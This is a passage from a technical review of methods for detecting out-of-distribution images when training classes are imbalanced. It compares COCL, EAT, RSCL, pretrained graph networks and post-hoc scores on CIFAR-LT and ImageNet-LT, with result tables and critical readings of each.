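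Miao and colleagues combined outlier exposure and an outlier class with the same three remedies for imbalance. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Remedy | CIFAR10-LT, outlier exposure (%) | CIFAR10-LT, outlier class (%) | CIFAR100-LT, outlier exposure (%) | CIFAR100-LT, outlier class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.76 | 89.91 | 73.52 | 73.56 |
| More weight for rare classes | 89.34 | 90.45 | 73.08 | 74.23 |
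| Rescaled final-layer weights | 89.58 | 90.95 | 73.62 | 74.57 |
| Logit adjustment | 89.46 | 91.56 | 73.44 | 74.77 |

Outlier exposure and the outlier class have practically the same AUROC without a remedy for class imbalance. On CIFAR10-LT, adding logit adjustment raises the AUROC of the outlier class by 1.65 points and lowers that of outlier exposure by 0.3 points, which is about the variation between training runs.

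Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to the target of equal probabilities, which they consider unsuitable for unequal classes. The ambiguous pictures suggest a more specific reason. The table below shows how subtracting the logarithms of the class frequencies after training affects these pictures. For the outlier class, the calculation weights the outliers by 0.05, as Miao and colleagues did.

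| Picture | Outlier exposure, top probability | The same, adjusted | Outlier class, outlier probability | The same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous airplane | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous truck | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Clear outlier | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With outlier exposure, the adjustment turns the equal probabilities of a clear outlier into a 40% probability for "truck". The ambiguous truck's probability rises by about as much, so the two stay close, and the ambiguous airplane's falls below both. The known-class probabilities add up to one, so redistributing them among the classes does not directly change the evidence that the input is an outlier. Building the adjustment into the training loss would avoid the false "truck" predictions, but the detection score would still not measure that evidence separately.

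An outlier class provides such a measure. Before the adjustment, the ambiguous truck has a high outlier probability only because trucks are rare in training. The adjustment removes the effect of this rarity, so the truck and the airplane get the same score, far from that of the clear outlier.

The outlier class also did better than outlier exposure on synthetic noise. Averaged over three kinds of noise, a CIFAR10-LT classifier reached an AUROC of 98.5% with an outlier class and 80.1% with outlier exposure. On one kind, randomly generated blobs, outlier exposure reached 43.8%, which is worse than chance.

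### COCL: two feature losses and a correction at test time

Calibrated outlier class learning (COCL) starts from the outlier class and adds three parts. The first separates tail classes from outliers in feature space. Each tail class gets a prototype, a vector that the network learns along with its weights. The loss for a tail-class image $x$ of class $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_t(x) = -\log \frac{e^{z(x)\cdot m_y/t}}{\sum_c e^{z(x)\cdot m_c/t} + \sum_{x'} e^{z(x)\cdot z(x')/t}}$$

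Here $m_c$ is the prototype of tail class $c$, $t$ is a temperature of 0.07, and the last sum covers the auxiliary outliers in the batch. The loss pulls a truck image towards the truck prototype and pushes it away from the other prototypes and from outliers. PASCL instead pulls truck images towards other truck images in the batch. In a random batch of 128 images from CIFAR10-LT, a truck image is the only one of its class about 60% of the time, whereas its prototype is always available.

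The second part separates head classes from outliers. For each outlier $x'$, it compares the squared distance to the farthest outlier in the batch, $x^p$, with the squared distance to a random head-class image, $x^n$:

$$\mathcal{L}_h(x') = \max\{0,\; \lVert z(x')-z(x^p)\rVert^2 - \lVert z(x')-z(x^n)\rVert^2 + 1\}$$

If a bicycle is at a squared distance of 1.2 from a brick wall and 0.8 from an airplane, the loss is 1.4. It is zero when the bicycle's squared distance from the airplane is at least 1 greater than its squared distance from the brick wall. The loss therefore pulls outliers together, which PASCL is designed not to do.

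The third part leaves the trained network unchanged and corrects its output at test time. With a correction strength of 1, the outlier probability becomes

$$P(\text{outlier}\mid x) = \frac{e^{z_{K+1}}}{e^{z_{K+1}} + \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{z_c}/\pi_c}$$

On CIFAR10-LT, this adds 0.9 to the airplane logit and 5.5 to the truck logit and leaves the outlier logit unchanged. Suppose a truck has a truck logit of 2, a bicycle has an airplane logit of 2, both have an outlier logit of 3, and all other logits are negligible. Both pictures start with an outlier probability of 73%. The correction lowers it to 1% for the truck and 52% for the bicycle. A bicycle that looked like a truck would also drop to 1%, so the method depends on outliers seldom getting high truck logits. Miao and colleagues argue that this usually holds.

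### Are the features at fault, or the outputs?

The two losses change the features, while the correction changes only the outputs, so testing them separately gives some indication of whether the problem is in the features or the outputs. The table gives AUROC and accuracy on tail classes.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT, AUROC (%) | CIFAR10-LT, tail accuracy (%) | CIFAR100-LT, AUROC (%) | CIFAR100-LT, tail accuracy (%) | ImageNet-LT, AUROC (%) | ImageNet-LT, tail accuracy (%) |
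|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | 89.91 | 56.52 | 73.56 | 12.06 | 68.67 | 8.02 |
| With both feature losses | 91.74 | 57.30 | 76.09 | 13.89 | 70.78 | 9.92 |
| With the correction | 92.06 | 76.57 | 75.51 | 28.44 | 70.37 | 26.03 |
| With all three (COCL) | 93.28 | 77.90 | 78.25 | 29.44 | 71.85 | 28.05 |

For classification, most of the improvement comes from correcting the outputs. The correction raises tail accuracy on CIFAR10-LT by 20 points without changing any feature, so the network must already have contained the information needed to recognise tail images. The feature losses add less than a point. Kang, Xie and colleagues found much the same when they retrained only the final layer.

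The two kinds of change contribute about equally to detection. The correction helps slightly more on CIFAR10-LT, and the feature losses help slightly more on the other two datasets. On CIFAR100-LT, their separate gains of 2.5 and 1.95 points add up to nearly the full method's 4.7 points, as one would expect if they fix different faults. On CIFAR10-LT and the third dataset, the separate gains add up to slightly more than the full method's gain.

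He et al. argue that the main difficulty is the severe lack of features for tail classes. Removing the bias in the outputs can't supply those missing features. The results on the larger datasets are compatible with this explanation. After the correction, tail accuracy is still only 28% on CIFAR100-LT and 26% on ImageNet-LT, where the smallest classes have five training images.

The correction also changes how much we can attribute to class frequencies. It multiplies the odds that an input belongs to a known class by $\sum_c p_c/\pi_c$, where $p_c$ is the softmax over the known classes. This is $K$ times the factor $\beta$ that follows from Bayes' rule when the class-conditional distributions stay fixed, and the constant $K$ doesn't affect the ranking. COCL's third part therefore corrects only for class frequency, and it gains 2.15 points on CIFAR10-LT.

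Liu, Fu and colleagues gained only 0.28 points from a constant correction at test time, but they multiplied probabilities instead of odds and may have corrected for class frequency twice. Miao and colleagues avoided both problems by correcting the odds of a classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Their result suggests that class frequencies explain more of the harm to detection than the 0.28-point gain implies.

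COCL's advantage over a plain outlier class shrinks as the classes become more equal in size. On CIFAR10-LT, it is 3.4 points at an imbalance ratio of 100, 1.4 at 50 and 0.5 at 10.

### EAT: several outlier classes and pasted objects

Wei, Wang and Zhang (2023) argue in *EAT* that a single class is a poor fit for outliers as different as a bicycle and a brick wall. Their method uses 3 outlier classes on CIFAR10-LT and 30 on CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT. The outliers need no human labels. At each training step, the method assigns each outlier image to the outlier class with the highest logit, and the loss makes the network more confident in that label. A bicycle with outlier logits of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 is assigned to the first outlier class for that step, but its label can change later. The detection score is the sum of the outlier-class probabilities, because the individual outlier classes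 have no meaning of their own.

Wei, Wang and Zhang support this choice with an argument about gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. They claim that the gradient of outlier exposure has a constant direction, while self-assigned labels vary the direction from image to image and so help training escape poor solutions. But the gradient of outlier exposure also depends on the image and the current weights, so it isn't constant.

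A more relevant difference is the effect on the known-class logits. For an outlier with probability $p_c$ for class $c$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is

$$p_c - \tfrac{1}{K}\ \ \text{(outlier exposure)}, \qquad p_c\ \ \text{(outlier classes)}$$

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to the derivative of the loss. Outlier exposure therefore raises an outlier's truck logit whenever its truck probability is below 10%, as it often will be on CIFAR10-LT. Training with one or more outlier classes instead lowers the outlier's logit for every known class.

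EAT also widens the narrow range of backgrounds in tail classes. It cuts a patch from a tail-class image, pastes it onto a head-class image or an auxiliary outlier, and keeps the tail-class label. A truck may then appear in front of a kitchen or a forest, so the network has to recognise the truck rather than the road. Some patches miss the object, which makes the label wrong, so EAT gives the composite images a weight of only 0.05 in the loss.

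EAT also trains three final layers on the same features and averages their outputs. It then fine-tunes these layers on the known classes with a logit-adjusted loss. The table shows the results when one part is removed, with house numbers as the only outliers.

| Version | CIFAR10-LT, AUROC (%) | CIFAR10-LT, accuracy (%) | CIFAR100-LT, AUROC (%) | CIFAR100-LT, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EAT | 97.92 | 81.31 | 83.11 | 46.23 |
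| Without self-assigned outlier labels | 84.91 | 77.48 | 74.04 | 46.68 |
| Without fine-tuning | 96.10 | 78.49 | 81.77 | 43.34 |
| Without pasted objects | 96.62 | 79.63 | 79.52 | 43.93 |
| With a single final layer | 97.08 | 80.38 | 80.70 | 45.82 |

The outlier labels have by far the largest effect of any part of EAT, but removing them does not show that several outlier classes are better than one. Without the labels, EAT's AUROC on CIFAR10-LT is 84.9%, about 10 points below what Wang and colleagues got from outlier exposure on the same house-number images, so this version is too weak to represent a good alternative. Miao and colleagues reached 95.1% on the same test with one plain outlier class and none of EAT's other parts.

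Pasted objects add 1.3 points on CIFAR10-LT and 3.6 on CIFAR100-LT. The house numbers are an unreliable test for such differences. Wei, Wang and Zhang say they chose this test set because most methods' results fluctuate on it. In Wang and colleagues' runs on CIFAR100-LT, the standard deviation on house numbers was 2 to 3 points, so the ranking of the EAT components that add less is uncertain. The gain from fine-tuning with logit adjustment is at least consistent with Miao and colleagues' finding that this correction works well with outlier classes.

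Over all six sets of outliers, EAT reached an AUROC of 75.5% on CIFAR100-LT, compared with 73.3% for PASCL. Wei, Wang and Zhang also report that, with thresholds that catch 95% of the outliers, EAT accepts and correctly labels 2,540 of 10,000 known-class test images, compared with 2,358 for PASCL. On ImageNet-LT, EAT's accuracy was 59.5% on head classes, almost 5 points higher than PASCL's, and 34.1% on tail classes, 2 points lower.

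The advantage depends on strong imbalance. At an imbalance ratio of 50 on CIFAR10-LT, EAT and PASCL have nearly the same AUROC (94.1% and 93.9%), and PASCL has the lower FPR95.

*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* provides a fairer comparison of one outlier class with several, because it reruns both DAC, an older method with one outlier class, and SOFL, which has several. SOFL's AUROC is higher by 0.7 points on CIFAR10-LT, 0.5 on CIFAR100-LT and 0.6 on ImageNet-LT, but its accuracy is lower on all three, by almost 5 points on CIFAR10-LT. Any benefit of several outlier classes therefore appears to be small, though the methods also differ in how they train.

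### Refined separate class learning

Refined separate class learning (RSCL), published in 2025 and then in the CVPR 2026 Findings, combines one outlier class with two contrastive losses, one for tail classes and one for head classes. It also uses the class temperatures from the previous section and selects among the auxiliary outliers. The table shows the effects of these two refinements on CIFAR100-LT.

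| Training | AUROC (%) | FPR95, rejection (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class only | 73.93 | 64.90 | 39.94 |
| With both contrastive losses | 74.15 | 65.81 | 40.11 |
| With both losses and class temperatures | 75.23 | 64.88 | 42.05 |
| With both losses and outlier selection | 75.29 | 63.33 | 41.70 |
| Full RSCL | 76.11 | 62.86 | 42.81 |

The contrastive losses alone achieve little, and each refinement adds about 1.1 points of AUROC to them.

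The temperature of a class falls as the square root of its relative size grows. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* justifies the square root as a way to avoid changing the temperatures of tail classes too drastically, but it changes them more, because relative sizes are below 1 and their square roots are larger. On CIFAR10-LT, the square root increases the drop in temperature from 0.8% to 9% for trucks and from 80% to 89% for airplanes. AUROC was higher with the square root (93.5% against 92.2%), but this may be because it lowers all temperatures further.

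To select auxiliary outliers for a batch, RSCL draws three times as many as it needs. For each one, it adds up the probabilities that the network gives to the tail classes. It then uses these sums to sort the outliers into three equal groups: those that resemble tail classes, those that resemble head classes, and neutral ones in between. For the first three quarters of training, RSCL uses equal numbers from each group. In the last quarter, it uses only neutral outliers, which the paper describes as the hardest to recognise.

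The mixed batches are closer to random sampling than their description suggests. The groups are thirds of a random draw, and each batch takes a third of each group, so every outlier is as likely to be selected as in a random sample, and only the proportions vary less between batches. The main change is the use of neutral outliers in the final quarter of training. This seems to work only as a last step, because training longer on mixed batches was better than training longer on neutral ones.

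RSCL has the best AUROC on all three datasets in its own comparison, but that comparison puts three competitors at a disadvantage. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* reran COCL without its test-time correction, and EAT and PASCL without fine-tuning, because RSCL uses neither technique. The table shows the reruns of EAT and COCL beside their original results.

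| Method | CIFAR10-LT, AUROC (%) | CIFAR10-LT, accuracy (%) | CIFAR100-LT, AUROC (%) | CIFAR100-LT, accuracy (%) | ImageNet-LT, AUROC (%) | ImageNet-LT, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAT, rerun | 90.98 | 78.74 | 72.97 | 42.71 | 69.55 | 43.74 |
| EAT, original | 92.87 | 81.31 | 75.45 | 46.23 | 69.84 | 46.79 |
| COCL, rerun | 91.66 | 74.87 | 74.68 | 41.80 | 72.10 | 42.71 |
| COCL, original | 93.28 | 81.56 | 78.25 | 46.41 | 71.85 | 51.11 |
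| RSCL | 93.46 | 79.14 | 76.11 | 42.81 | 78.90 | 46.19 |

The original COCL has an AUROC 2.1 points higher than RSCL's on CIFAR100-LT and practically equal to it on CIFAR10-LT, although the paper states that RSCL still detects outliers better than the original versions of COCL and EAT. The original COCL also has higher accuracy than RSCL on all three datasets. The missing correction probably explains much of the gap between COCL's two results on CIFAR100-LT, but not all of it, since Miao and colleagues' own version without the correction had an AUROC of 76.1%.

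RSCL's clearest lead is on ImageNet-LT, where it is 7 points ahead of the original COCL. But simpler methods also scored high in the reruns. SOFL, which has no correction for imbalance, reached 76.2%, 2.7 points behind RSCL.

The differences nearly disappear at milder imbalance. On CIFAR100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 20, RSCL has an AUROC of 78.7% and COCL has 78.5%, even though COCL again runs without its correction.

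RSCL could use the same correction, because it has an outlier class and trains with ordinary cross-entropy. The correction needs only the class counts and requires no retraining. It raised AUROC by 1.7 to 2.2 points when applied to Miao and colleagues' plain outlier class, and by 1.1 to 2.2 points when their feature losses were also used. The published tests of RSCL do not include the correction.

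## Network design and pretraining

The methods described so far use the same layers to recognise known classes and to reject outliers. Training a network to reject outliers can make it worse at recognising the known classes. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by about two points compared with ordinary training on CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT, although it raised accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR10-LT. Anudeep and Sundaresan argue that learning to reject outliers can take up capacity that the network needs for the boundaries of rare classes. One response is to give each task some layers of its own, and another is to start from features already learned from a larger dataset.

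### Separate layers for classification

PASCL's auxiliary branch gives classification its own final layer and its own batch normalisation. Batch normalisation keeps the values inside a network in a similar range. For a value $x$ in one channel of a layer, it computes

$$\hat x = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance over the current batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then multiplies the result by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. During training it keeps running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, which it uses at test time.

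With outlier exposure, batch normalization computes its statistics from both known-class images and auxiliary outliers. Suppose a channel averages 1 on known-class images and 3 on outliers, with a variance of 1 in each group. An evenly mixed batch has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so a typical known-class image gets a normalized value of −0.71 instead of 0. Wang and colleagues argue that mixed statistics help detection but are not the best choice for classification.

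Training has two stages. The first stage trains the whole network with PASCL's losses. The second copies the normalisation layers and the final layer, freezes the original network, and trains the copies for three epochs on known classes only, with the logit-adjusted loss. At test time, each image passes through the network twice, once with the original layers to get the detection score and once with the copies to get the label. The table shows the effect of copying different layers on ImageNet-LT.

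| Layers copied and retrained | Accuracy (%) | Model size (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.32 | 94.11 |
| Batch normalisation | 43.42 | 94.30 |
| Final layer | 44.57 | 94.20 |
| Both | 45.49 | 94.38 |
| All layers | 45.12 | 188.23 |

Copying both the normalisation layers and the final layer adds 4.2 points of accuracy and increases the model's size by only 0.3%. But it requires a second pass, which roughly doubles the computation, because normalisation layers occur throughout the network. Copying only the final layer adds 3.3 points and would need only one pass, since both final layers would use the same features.

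Much of the accuracy gain may come from logit adjustment rather than from the separate layers. On CIFAR100-LT, the branch raises accuracy by 2.8 points, while adding logit adjustment directly to outlier exposure raises it by 2.7. On CIFAR10-LT, the gains are 0.9 and 0.6 points, respectively. Adding logit adjustment directly lowered AUROC only slightly, so the separate layers seem to prevent only a small loss in detection.

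EAT, which uses outlier classes, also fine-tunes its normalisation and final layers on known classes, but it then uses the same layers for both classification and outlier detection. The fine-tuning improved detection, so separate layers for the two tasks seem more useful with outlier exposure than with outlier classes.

### Several final layers on shared features

An ensemble averages the outputs of several classifiers, so their errors partly cancel. Wei and colleagues avoid training several complete networks by giving EAT three final layers, or heads, that share the same features. For CIFAR10-LT, each head has 512 × 13 weights, or about 6,700, of the network's more than 11 million. Training minimises the sum of the heads' losses. The table shows the results with house numbers as outliers.

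| Heads | CIFAR10-LT, AUROC (%) | CIFAR10-LT, FPR95, rejection (%) | CIFAR100-LT, AUROC (%) | CIFAR100-LT, FPR95, rejection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.08 | 13.86 | 80.70 | 52.86 |
| 2 | 97.62 | 11.43 | 82.13 | 50.51 |
| 3 | 97.92 | 9.87 | 83.11 | 47.78 |

Both measures improve with each added head, but accuracy rises by less than a point from one head to three. On CIFAR10-LT, EAT's FPR95 on this test has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the total improvement in FPR95 is about two standard deviations.

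The heads start from different random weights, but they would still tend towards the same solution if they trained on the same labels, because cross-entropy is convex in a head's weights when the features are fixed. In EAT, each head assigns its own outlier labels, so one head may group a bicycle with a brick wall while another separates them. Extra heads, like corrections to the output, can't separate inputs that have the same features.

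### Is a good classifier enough?

If better classifiers also detect outliers better, special training for detection may be unnecessary. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argued this in *Open-Set Recognition* for classifiers trained on balanced data without auxiliary outliers.

Their argument relies on calibration. With unlimited data, minimising cross-entropy gives a perfectly calibrated classifier, whose low confidence marks predictions that are likely to be wrong. A classifier with a lower test error is presumably closer to this ideal. If low confidence also indicates a new class, the more accurate classifier should be better at detecting new classes. This assumption about new classes is the weakest step, because calibration concerns inputs from the training distribution and does not constrain the confidence given to outliers.

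To support the argument, Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on some classes of several standard datasets and held out the other classes as outliers. Across datasets and three training methods, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. Some of this correlation may reflect differences between datasets, since handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell apart from new classes, while both tasks are hard on Tiny ImageNet.

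Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because all the networks have the same known classes. The outliers came from either 1,000 other classes similar to the known ones or 1,000 dissimilar ones. Across different network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for similar outliers and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both. Vaze and colleagues also beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks using only longer training, stronger image augmentation, label smoothing, and the highest logit as the detection score.

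Wei and colleagues tested the claim on CIFAR100-LT with two methods built for accuracy on long-tailed data. RIDE combines several expert classifiers, and GLMC trains on mixtures of images. The table also includes results for ordinary training, outlier exposure and EAT alone.

| Method | Auxiliary outliers | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 40.97 | 61.00 |
| RIDE | No | 48.49 | 66.18 |
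| GLMC | No | 54.51 | 65.01 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 39.04 | 72.91 |
| EAT | Yes | 46.23 | 75.45 |
| RIDE with EAT | Yes | 47.94 | 72.41 |
| GLMC with EAT | Yes | 52.30 | 73.07 |

GLMC is 6 points more accurate than RIDE, but its AUROC is 1.2 points lower. Adding EAT improves detection by 6 points for RIDE and 8 for GLMC, but lowers GLMC's accuracy by 2.2 points.

Two models are enough to show that the more accurate classifier isn't always the better detector, but not that accuracy and detection are uncorrelated. If the two measures followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.88, the more accurate model would be the worse detector in about 16% of random pairs, and with a correlation of 0.63, in 28%. Wei and colleagues don't report variation between runs for RIDE and GLMC, so a difference of 1.2 points could be partly chance. Both methods detect outliers better than ordinary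 training does, which agrees with Vaze and colleagues.

The gain from adding EAT does not test their claim either, because EAT uses auxiliary outlier images. These images matter more for AUROC than accuracy does in this comparison, since outlier exposure is 15 points less accurate than GLMC but has an AUROC 8 points higher.

Among methods that train on auxiliary outliers, accuracy seems to be a poor guide to out-of-distribution detection. In Wang and colleagues' results for five such methods on CIFAR10-LT, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.03, though this is a rough estimate because there were so few methods. AUROC can also change with the detection score while accuracy stays the same. Udayangani and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR100-LT to an accuracy of 56.0%, and its AUROC was 79.0% with the maximum softmax probability, 74.9% with the Mahalanobis distance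 and 72.6% with the distance to the nearest training images.

Class imbalance probably further weakens the link between accuracy and out-of-distribution detection, because logit adjustment can raise accuracy on long-tailed data by several points just by moving the boundaries between known classes. On balanced data, a large gain in accuracy usually requires better features, which can also help detection.

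### A graph of images on pretrained features

Pretraining can help rare classes because the network first learns general features from other data, then only has to learn from 50 images of trucks which of those features matter. Udayangani and colleagues build their method on such features. For the CIFAR experiments, they use a ResNet18 pretrained to classify ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

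The network's batch normalisation layers start with running means and variances from the pretraining images. They first update these layers for 20 epochs on the new training images, including auxiliary outliers, and leave the other layers unchanged. They call this step Gaussianization, but it only brings each channel's mean close to 0 and its variance close to 1, so a channel whose values form two separate peaks would still have two peaks.

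Next, they link each image to the seven images with the most similar features. A graph convolutional network then combines the features of linked images. Each of its three layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\big)$$

The rows of $H^{(l)}$ are the images' feature vectors. $\tilde A$ has a 1 for each link, including one from every image to itself, and $\tilde D$ contains each image's number of links. $W^{(l)}$ holds learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. If a truck and its seven neighbours have eight links each, the layer replaces the truck's vector with the average of all eight vectors, then applies $W^{(l)}$ and $\sigma$. Averaging with other trucks cancels some of the picture's peculiarities, while averaging with bicycles makes the truck look more like an outlier.

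The graph network trains with ordinary outlier exposure. At test time, the method builds a new graph from the test images. The table shows how much each part contributes.

| Features and classifier | CIFAR10-LT, AUROC (%) | CIFAR10-LT, tail accuracy (%) | CIFAR100-LT, AUROC (%) | CIFAR100-LT, tail accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, outlier exposure | 89.77 | 62.80 | 72.91 | 18.04 |
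| No pretraining, graph network | 84.25 | 56.62 | 73.93 | 23.82 |
| Pretrained, linear classifier | 91.37 | 59.76 | 72.17 | 25.84 |
| The same with Gaussianization | 92.59 | 66.28 | 78.01 | 33.38 |
| Gaussianization, deeper classifier without a graph | 96.73 | 80.61 | 83.83 | 44.13 |
| Gaussianization, graph network | 97.43 | 88.76 | 85.09 | 51.17 |

The full method improves AUROC over outlier exposure by 7.7 points on CIFAR10-LT and 12.2 on CIFAR100-LT, but the graph accounts for little of this gain. A classifier with the same number of layers and weights, but no links between images, comes within 0.7 and 1.3 points of the full method. Compared with that classifier, the graph mainly shifts accuracy from head to tail classes, adding 8 and 7 points on tail classes and losing about 4 on head classes. Udayangani and colleagues attribute the loss to oversmoothing, in which too much averaging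 removes the distinctive features of well-learned classes.

Pretraining and the deeper classifier together remove most of the harm from imbalance. With outlier exposure and no pretraining, AUROC is 11 points lower on CIFAR100-LT than on balanced CIFAR-100, but with the graph method it is only 2.1 points lower. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding drops are 6.9 and 0.4 points. A larger pretrained network helps further. ViT-L/16, a vision transformer, reached 86.8% on CIFAR100-LT without a graph and 89.3% with one.

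The graph method also needs many test images at once. The main results use a graph of the entire test set, and the table shows performance with smaller random batches on CIFAR100-LT.

| Test images per graph | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 69.15 | 32.90 |
| 2,048 | 79.81 | 50.45 |
| 8,192 | 83.84 | 59.42 |
| All | 85.09 | 62.97 |

The classifier without a graph has an AUROC of 83.8% and an accuracy of 61.6%, and it can process images one at a time. The graph network matches its AUROC only with batches of 8,192 images, probably because smaller batches contain too few suitable neighbours. If half of a batch of 512 belongs to known classes, each of the hundred classes averages fewer than three images, so most of an image's seven neighbours must come from outside its class. On CIFAR10-LT, where such a batch has about 26 images per class, the AUROC is still 96.0%.

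These test sets contain the same number of images from each known class. If trucks were as rare in deployment as in CIFAR10-LT's training set, a batch of 2,048 images, half from known classes, would contain about four trucks. The graph's advantage on tail classes may therefore not carry over to imbalanced test data.

### Outliers that appeared in pretraining

A network's pretraining data may include the test outliers' classes, perhaps with labels. Vaze and colleagues noticed this with a vision transformer that detected outliers better than expected from its accuracy. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the categories they had held out.

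Udayangani and colleagues say that they chose pretrained models to avoid such leakage. In their one check, they removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data, and AUROC on CIFAR10-LT fell only from 97.4% to 96.6%, so the method doesn't depend on having seen many extra images of the known classes, such as trucks and ships. But they didn't remove classes related to the outliers. Tiny ImageNet, one of the six outlier sets, consists of 200 ImageNet classes, and the network had learned to recognise many of those.

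However, prior exposure does not seem to explain most of the improvement. The graph method removes about two thirds of PASCL's ranking errors on Tiny ImageNet (AUROC rises from 87.1% to 95.6%) and more than 90% on the textures and LSUN. If recognising familiar outliers were the main cause, the gain should be largest on Tiny ImageNet.

The ImageNet-LT result has a different problem, because the pretrained network had already seen over a thousand images of most of the classes that ImageNet-LT makes rare. The network comes from DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, and DINO's standard networks were trained on the full ImageNet, of which ImageNet-LT is a subset. Even so, AUROC rose only from 72.3% with ordinary fine-tuning of the same network to 74.8%. Refined separate class learning reached 78.9% without pretraining in its own paper's experiments.

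### Vision-language models

CLIP and similar models have an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify an image, the operator writes a prompt for each known class, such as "a photo of a truck", and the model chooses the prompt whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the basic out-of-distribution detector, which computes a score for the image and rejects it if the score is below a threshold. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys newer detectors and sorts them by their use of images and text.

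*T-QPM* (2026) summarises several methods that detect out-of-distribution inputs by comparing images with text. MCM uses text vectors as class prototypes and needs no further training. NegLabel adds labels from outside the known classes, so an image of a bicycle can match a word other than "airplane" or "truck". LoCoOp learns its prompts, and DPM compares an image with text and with visual patterns from training images of the known classes.

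MCM could avoid much of the problem with rare classes, because its vector for "truck" is the same whether the operator has 50 truck images or 5,000. The model may still handle classes worse if they were rare in its pretraining data. With DPM, the operator's class sizes could matter again, since 50 truck images give a less reliable visual pattern than 5,000 airplane images. The long-tailed comparisons by Wang, Miao, Wei, Udayangani and their colleagues include no detector of this kind, so they provide no evidence on either point.

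For these models, an outlier is any input outside the operator's list of classes, whether or not the model has seen similar inputs before. A bicycle can be an outlier for CLIP, even though CLIP has almost certainly seen captioned bicycles. This is fine if the system will encounter everyday objects, but good results on such outliers are little evidence that it would detect a newly discovered disease or a new kind of machine.

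### Gradient Short-Circuit

Post-hoc methods leave the trained network unchanged and alter only the detection score. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, assume that an outlier's high confidence often depends on a few features, while a known-class image has support from many. Their method takes four steps:

1. Compute the features and logits as usual.
2. Find how strongly each feature affects the logit of the predicted class, using the gradient.
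3. Set the 5% of features with the strongest effect to zero.
4. Estimate the new logits from the gradient, without a second pass through the later layers, and compute the energy.

If the method acts on the features just before the final layer, the gradient of the logit $w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$ is the weight vector $w_c$. The method would then remove the same features from every image with the same predicted class, and the estimate in the last step would be exact. Gu and colleagues report small errors in that estimate, so the method probably acts slightly earlier in the network.

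The assumption about known classes may fail for rare ones. A network trained on few trucks may recognise them by only a few features, and removing those features would make real trucks look like outliers. Anudeep and Sundaresan similarly object that methods that suppress features by a global rule can discard weak but informative signals from rare classes.

Gu and colleagues tested their method on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 50, without auxiliary outliers. The table gives averages over five sets of outliers.

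| Detection score | AUROC (%) | FPR95, acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.91 | 93.18 |
| Energy | 57.32 | 86.15 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 81.75 | 58.11 |
| ConjNorm, a density estimate | 82.86 | 52.00 |
| Gradient Short-Circuit | 83.97 | 49.11 |

The two scores based on distance or density in feature space outperform the two standard output scores by more than 20 points, and Gradient Short-Circuit adds only 1.1 points to the better of them. This suggests that much of the information about outliers in the features is lost in the ordinary outputs. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* applies the same idea, using a form of Mahalanobis distance designed for rare classes, which have too few images to estimate their own covariance matrices.

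Results vary widely across the five outlier sets. On Places365, Gradient Short-Circuit has an AUROC of 59.8%, no better than the maximum softmax probability at 60.1%. The five sets exclude CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the hardest outliers in the usual CIFAR100-LT benchmark, so the average of 84% is not comparable with the results of COCL or PATT. Gu and colleagues do not separate head from tail classes, so the objection about rare classes remains untested.

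Some of the paper's other results also warrant caution. In its ImageNet comparisons, six competing methods have the same figures, to two decimal places, for two different networks on all four sets of outliers, which separate experiments would almost never produce. The default version of Gradient Short-Circuit also has two FPR95 values on balanced CIFAR-100, 23.2% in the main comparison and 25.8% in the later tests of its settings. That 2.6-point gap is nearly as large as the method's 2.9-point lead over ConjNorm on the long-tailed data.

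## Hard cases: similar classes, misleading backgrounds, new conditions and rare diseases

Outliers are hardest to detect when they resemble the known classes. For example, CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks but none for large trucks, which are a class in CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on CIFAR100-LT should therefore accept pickup trucks and reject large trucks, although the two are similar.

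### Similar and distant outliers

Miao, Pang and colleagues report a separate AUROC for each of six sets of outliers. The table shows the results on four of them for classifiers trained on CIFAR100-LT.

| Test outliers | Outlier exposure (%) | Outlier class (%) | COCL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.60 | 60.29 | 62.05 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 68.22 | 69.56 | 71.87 |
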